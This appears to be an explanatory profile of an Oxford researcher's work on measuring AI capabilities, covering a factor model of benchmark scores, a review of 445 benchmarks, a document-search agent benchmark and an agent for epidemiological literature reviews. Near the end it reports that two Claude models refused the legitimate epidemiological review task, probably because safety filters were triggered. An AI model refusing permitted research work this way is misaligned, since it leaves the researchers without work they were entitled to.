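Kearns's method did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, and its average error was about a fifth lower. One subtask, Temporal sequences, accounts for about 70% of that reduction in error. Kearns reports that the difference between the methods is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), but he still says in his conclusion that his method outperforms the alternative. His test was weaker than it needed to be because it treated the two lists of errors as unrelated. Comparing the methods subtask by subtask, using the same published figures, gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is more encouraging but still well within what chance could produce.

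Even a clear win would have been hard to interpret, because the two methods differ in the transformation, the use of size and the treatment of error, and any of these could explain the gain. Kearns's method estimated capabilities from transformed scores with size included, but he calculated the principal components from raw scores, as Ruan and colleagues had done. He also calls the hidden subtasks out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data used to build the model, but they all come from the same benchmark and use multiple choice, so this is a mild test of generalisation.

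### Which models, and which tests

Many models on the leaderboard are slight variations on one another, such as fine-tuned versions, merged models and clones. For this reason, Ilić and Gignac kept only 591 of the 3,862 models they took from an earlier version of the same leaderboard. Kearns describes their filtering but did none of his own, so his 4,395 models provide fewer than 4,395 independent pieces of evidence. A large AIC difference therefore means less than it would with unrelated models, and some factors might reflect contrasts between a few popular model families.

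How much this matters is uncertain. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results with more loosely filtered samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, although they had removed the closest duplicates from those too. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran 18,000 simulated conditions and found that some common methods give unreliable rankings when the set of models is small or its abilities don't follow a normal distribution. They tested methods that work question by question, not Kearns's, and his sample is not small. But a leaderboard with many related models is likely to have clustered abilities.

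The method is also hard to apply in practice because it needs parameter counts, which many leading developers don't publish. Ruan and colleagues calculate their components from scores alone, so they could include GPT-4. Training compute, a related figure, is also getting harder to find. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found no estimate of it for 19 of 27 closed systems, including every closed system from 2026 in the sample. A researcher could leave out size and use the transformed factor model, which gives nearly the same factors, but would lose the part of the model that Kearns considers most important.

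Kearns acknowledges several other limits. His analysis was exploratory, so the software found whatever factors suited the data, and he did not test a theory stated in advance. He can't show that size or capabilities cause the scores, because he observed existing models without altering them. The tasks are contrived and very different from real work, and they don't cover safety. He suggested that others extend the approach to safety benchmarks, where he thought the need was more urgent. A later project, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looks for hidden factors in 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight such benchmarks. It uses item response theory instead of Kearns's model.

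The thesis also argues more broadly that researchers should not apply theories of human cognition to AI unchanged. Kearns cautions against crediting a language model with mathematical reasoning for doing well on a mathematics test, as we would a person. He points out that, unlike a person's score, a model's can be predicted from its parameter count and may be affected by test questions in its training data. He prefers to work from the bottom up, inferring capabilities from benchmark results while keeping psychology's methods for dealing with error.

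The failure of Ilić and Gignac's four-ability model gives Kearns some support, although their tests may have been a poor match for the four abilities. Contamination is a weaker reason, since people can also rehearse a test in advance. The argument from model size is better, because size is an obvious rival explanation for any general factor in AI scores and has no close equivalent in human testing. Kearns still relies on a human idea of ability when he describes his second factor as involving "semantic intuition".

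## The review of 445 benchmarks and the doctoral research

Kearns began his doctorate at the Oxford Internet Institute in October 2025, straight after his master's course. The institute's profile of him lists Mahdi as his adviser and a Clarendon Scholarship, which Oxford awards to top doctoral applicants. He also holds a scholarship from Jesus College.

Mahdi leads the Reasoning with Machines Lab, which created LingOly-TOO, the benchmark of respelled language puzzles. The institute's page *Reasoning with Machines AI Lab* lists four research areas: testing how well language models reason, working out why they fail, studying how people rely on their reasoning, and designing tests that keep up with new models. Another doctoral researcher there, Andrew Bean, won a Clarendon Scholarship in 2022 and had already worked with Kearns on two earlier studies.

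*Measuring what Matters* appeared in December 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Bean is the first of its 42 authors and Kearns is the second. Mahdi and Luc Rocher are the senior authors. The institute's pre-conference notice, *Oxford researchers to explore metrics and fairness at NeurIPS 2025* (2025), lists Kearns as one of five lead authors and one of three presenters. The institute had announced the paper only a month after he began his doctorate, so he must have done most of the work as a master's student.

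### How the reviewers worked

The team wanted to know whether benchmark developers give good reasons to believe that their tests measure what they claim to. They started with 46,114 papers from six conferences on machine learning and language processing, the latest from 2024. Of these, 2,189 had "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract. The team then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove papers that weren't about what language models can do, didn't introduce a test, or needed audio or video. Twenty-nine experts divided up the remaining 522 papers and kept 445.

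The team had compared GPT-4o mini's decisions with human ones on a sample of 50 papers, where it reached an F1 score of 84%. The model probably rejected some suitable papers, which no expert would have seen.

For each paper, an expert answered questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what its creators concluded. Two people independently reviewed 46 randomly chosen papers. Their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale (kappa) where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means the two reviewers would give the same answer about 76% of the time, so any percentage that depends on the experts' judgment is approximate.

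### What they found

Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, the figure that the OII put first in its press release, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025). These methods help readers judge whether a difference in scores is luck. Suppose one model gets 140 of 200 questions right and another gets 146. The second is 3 percentage points ahead, but each score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the lead could easily be luck.

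Definitions were a second weakness. *Measuring what Matters* reports that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were testing, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". About 41% of all the papers therefore had a widely agreed definition.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query, while 28.5% used only artificial ones, such as answering questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. About half the papers (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, and 32.4% compared the models with people.

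Two of the review's figures are inconsistent. According to the results, 42.6% of benchmarks reuse data from earlier benchmarks. According to the recommendations, 38.2% reuse data from earlier benchmarks or human exams. The second figure can't be lower than the first, because the second group includes the first. The difference is too small to affect the review's argument, but anyone quoting either figure may want to check how the paper defines it.

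### Eight recommendations

The team turned these findings into eight recommendations, each with a checklist. They address four kinds of fault.

| Fault | Recommendations | Finding from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can say exactly what the score means | Define the phenomenon; justify construct validity | 22% of papers gave no definition |
| Something else affects the score | Measure only the phenomenon; prepare for contamination | 21.1% of benchmarks required a structured answer format |
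| The questions are a poor sample | Build a representative dataset; acknowledge the limits of reused data | 12.3% used only data that was easy to get |
| The creators misread the results | Use statistics to compare models; analyse the errors | 84% used no uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |

The required answer format, for example, can affect the score. A reasoning test might have 100 logic puzzles and accept answers only in JSON, a data format with strict punctuation rules. Model A solves 80 puzzles but gets the format right only 60% of the time, so it scores about 48. Model B solves 60 and always gets the format right, so it scores 60. Anyone who sees only the scores will think B is better at reasoning.

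The review recommends separately testing the skill that confounds the result. Here, the testers could give each model a finished answer and ask it only to convert that answer to JSON, which would show that A's problem was formatting. They could also allow retries, or use another model to extract the answer from prose, as long as they check that model's accuracy. A company that feeds a model's answers into other software may care about both skills, but it needs to know which one is failing.

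Poor sampling is harder to notice. The American maths exam AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its authors choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that borrows its questions may therefore give a misleading idea of how well a model handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

The team also applied the checklist to GSM8K, a well-known set of primary-school maths problems, and judged it "generally valid" for that kind of maths, but models did noticeably worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because of contamination. The team also thought GSM8K's creators should have explained how solving such problems relates to general logical reasoning.

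### How far the review reaches

All the papers had passed peer review at academic conferences by 2024. AI companies also publish benchmarks without formal peer review, and the authors acknowledge that their method misses these. The 16% figure therefore describes only benchmarks that conference reviewers had accepted, and the tests that companies use now could be better or worse. The review also gives every benchmark equal weight, regardless of how many researchers use it.

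Another limitation is that the experts assessed how each paper designed and justified its benchmark, but didn't test whether benchmarks that follow the recommendations better predict how models perform in real use. That seems likely, but a benchmark could satisfy the whole checklist and still predict poorly.

Four of the review's authors, including Kearns, wrote about it for the AI publication Transformer. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, they report that the vast majority of the benchmarks fell short in at least one of five key areas, but are optimistic that researchers can fix this. A decade ago, AI tests measured clear-cut skills such as recognising handwritten digits. Today's tests are meant to measure reasoning and harmlessness, and the authors argue that the methods haven't caught up.

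Bean and colleagues also write that about half the papers gave no clear definition of what they were measuring. This is less precise than the review, where they count missing and contested definitions separately. They mention that an academic who reviewed their study described the recommendations as, in some sense, "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper". That is a fair criticism of the recommendations' originality, but the review shows that researchers often ignored these practices.

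### Telescopes and lenses

Kearns's doctoral research is on the metrology of frontier AI systems, the scientific study of how to measure the most advanced models. In the OII announcement of his thesis prize, he called evaluations "our 'telescopes' into this capability space" and said he hoped the thesis "helps polish the lenses". His structured capabilities model is intended to separate an AI system's abilities from errors in the tests.

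The comparison with astronomy fails in one important way, because a benchmark can become less accurate when people use it. Unlike stars, which don't change when astronomers build a better telescope, AI methods change as developers work to raise their scores on popular benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* warns that these methods gradually become specialised for the tests, even if nobody cheats.

*Full-Stack Alignment*, by Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), describes a similar problem outside AI testing. It argues that an AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still harm people if the operator's goals are bad for them. For example, a user of a social network wants meaningful connection. The recommendation system records this as engagement, the company as daily active users and the market as quarterly revenue, and at each step more of what the user wanted is lost. The paper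 proposes aligning institutions as well as AI, using "thick models of value" that distinguish lasting values from impulses and addictions and include people's reasons for holding those values. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical. Kearns is one of eight core contributors among more than 30 authors, so he may not hold every view in the paper.

### Agents that search documents

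In 2026 Kearns co-wrote two papers on agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps and use tools such as search engines. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* has 15 authors, with Kearns listed fifth. The first author, Łukasz Borchmann, works at the data company Snowflake. Borchmann, Van Landeghem and colleagues presented the paper in July at ICML, another leading machine learning conference.

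Their benchmark, MADQA, has 2,250 human-written questions about 800 PDF documents totaling 18,619 pages. One question asks for Minnesota's total excess revenue from building permits between 2014 and 2019. No document covers the whole period, so an agent has to find two reports and add up the figures. Only 17.3% of the questions need information from more than one page.

Borchmann and colleagues used the framework from *Measuring what Matters* to check their own benchmark. They tested whether simple word matching would be enough by searching for single words from each question, which typically returned about 4,000 pages. They also asked six models to answer without the documents, and the models got 11.2% right on average. About 3 points of that came from lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers, and the rest probably came from memory. The framework was useful here, but Kearns and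 Mahdi worked on both papers, so this isn't independent evidence of its influence.

They then gave people and agents the same keyword search engine and a test set of 500 questions. The best agent, which used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, got 82.2% right, the same as the people. People scored 99.4% when given the correct pages, so most of their difficulty was in finding the information.

People and Gemini 3 Pro scored equally but searched differently. People had the right answer after their first query about 50% of the time, compared with 12% for Gemini 3 Pro, which caught up by searching repeatedly. The researchers conclude that agents use brute force to make up for weak planning. They also warn that one "step" can involve different amounts of work in different systems, so the gap on the first query may partly reflect what counts as a step.

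They also measured whether agents waste effort on questions they will get wrong. They sorted the questions from least to most effort, then added each result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus the average accuracy to a running total. The score, called the Kuiper statistic, is the difference between the highest and lowest values of that total.

Suppose an agent gets 8 of 10 questions right. Each correct answer adds 0.2 to the total and each wrong one subtracts 0.8. If the two mistakes are on the questions that took the most effort, the total rises to 1.6, which is the score, before falling back to zero. If the mistakes are fifth and tenth in order of effort, the total never passes 0.8. A high score usually means that the agent worked hardest on questions it failed.

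People scored 14.6, Gemini 3 Pro 25.8 and GPT-5 Mini 73.2. The comparison between people and Gemini is the fairest, because the highest possible score depends on accuracy and they were equally accurate. GPT-5 Mini was right only 66.9% of the time, which raised its highest possible score.

People also correctly answered 54 questions that Gemini 3 Pro got wrong, and the model correctly answered 53 that the people got wrong. If someone could always tell which to believe, the combined score would be about 93%. The researchers see this as a sign of different abilities, but some of the difference may be due to human carelessness. In 64% of the cases where only the people failed, they had found the right page but misread it, which the researchers put down to tiredness.

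Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 80.6% right with the simple search engine, but 70.5% when it could write its own code to work through the whole collection. With code, it processed over 270 million tokens (chunks of text) at a cost of $850. The newest model in the study is from December 2025, and the documents are all in English and mostly American, so these results may not hold for later models or other kinds of document.

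### Agents that review the literature

The second paper, *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), introduces AgentSLR, a system that carries out systematic literature reviews of research on infectious diseases. Such a review tries to find every relevant study on a question and combine the results, which can mean screening thousands of papers. AgentSLR searches databases, screens abstracts and then full papers, extracts the data and drafts a report. GPT-4o mini had done similar work on a small scale for the benchmark review. The Reasoning with Machines Lab has published the code for both AgentSLR and MADQA.

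The researchers compared its decisions with those of epidemiologists who had reviewed the literature on diseases such as Ebola, Lassa fever and Zika. Their dataset covers 16,248 papers. They scored each stage separately, except the final report, so that a good result at one stage couldn't hide a bad one at another.

Extraction was the hardest stage to score. One paper may report several estimates of how many people each patient infects, for different places or age groups, and an agent may attach the right number to the wrong group. The researchers first checked whether the agent had detected that a paper contained relevant data, then whether it had produced the right number of records. Finally, they paired its records with the experts' to maximize total similarity and compared the details.

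Of the five models, Kimi K2.5 was best at screening abstracts, with an F1 score of 0.77, and gpt-oss-120b was best at screening full papers, with 0.87. No model averaged more than 0.67 on the details of the extracted data. Price was a poor predictor of quality. GPT-5.2 cost $1,348 per disease and averaged 0.69 across the stages, while gpt-oss-120b cost about $14 and averaged 0.70. The researchers also tried Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but both refused, probably because the epidemiological terms triggered safety filters.

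A relevant paper that the system rejects early is unlikely to be recovered later. gpt-oss-120b kept 81% of the papers the experts had included when it did all the screening, and 92% when people screened the abstracts first. Part of that gain is automatic, because the experts' decisions also served as the answer key.

Six epidemiologists then checked a sample of what gpt-oss-120b had extracted. They rated its competence at 4.23 out of 7 for figures such as infection rates, close to what they would accept from a tool under moderate supervision. For mathematical models of how a disease spreads, they rated it only 2.80 and judged most of what it had extracted irrelevant. The researchers conclude that such systems can help experts but aren't reliable enough to work unsupervised. They estimate that AgentSLR takes 20 hours per disease, compared with 385 hours of human work, but the 20 hours is only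 the system's running time. They leave to future research how much time experts save after checking and correcting the results.
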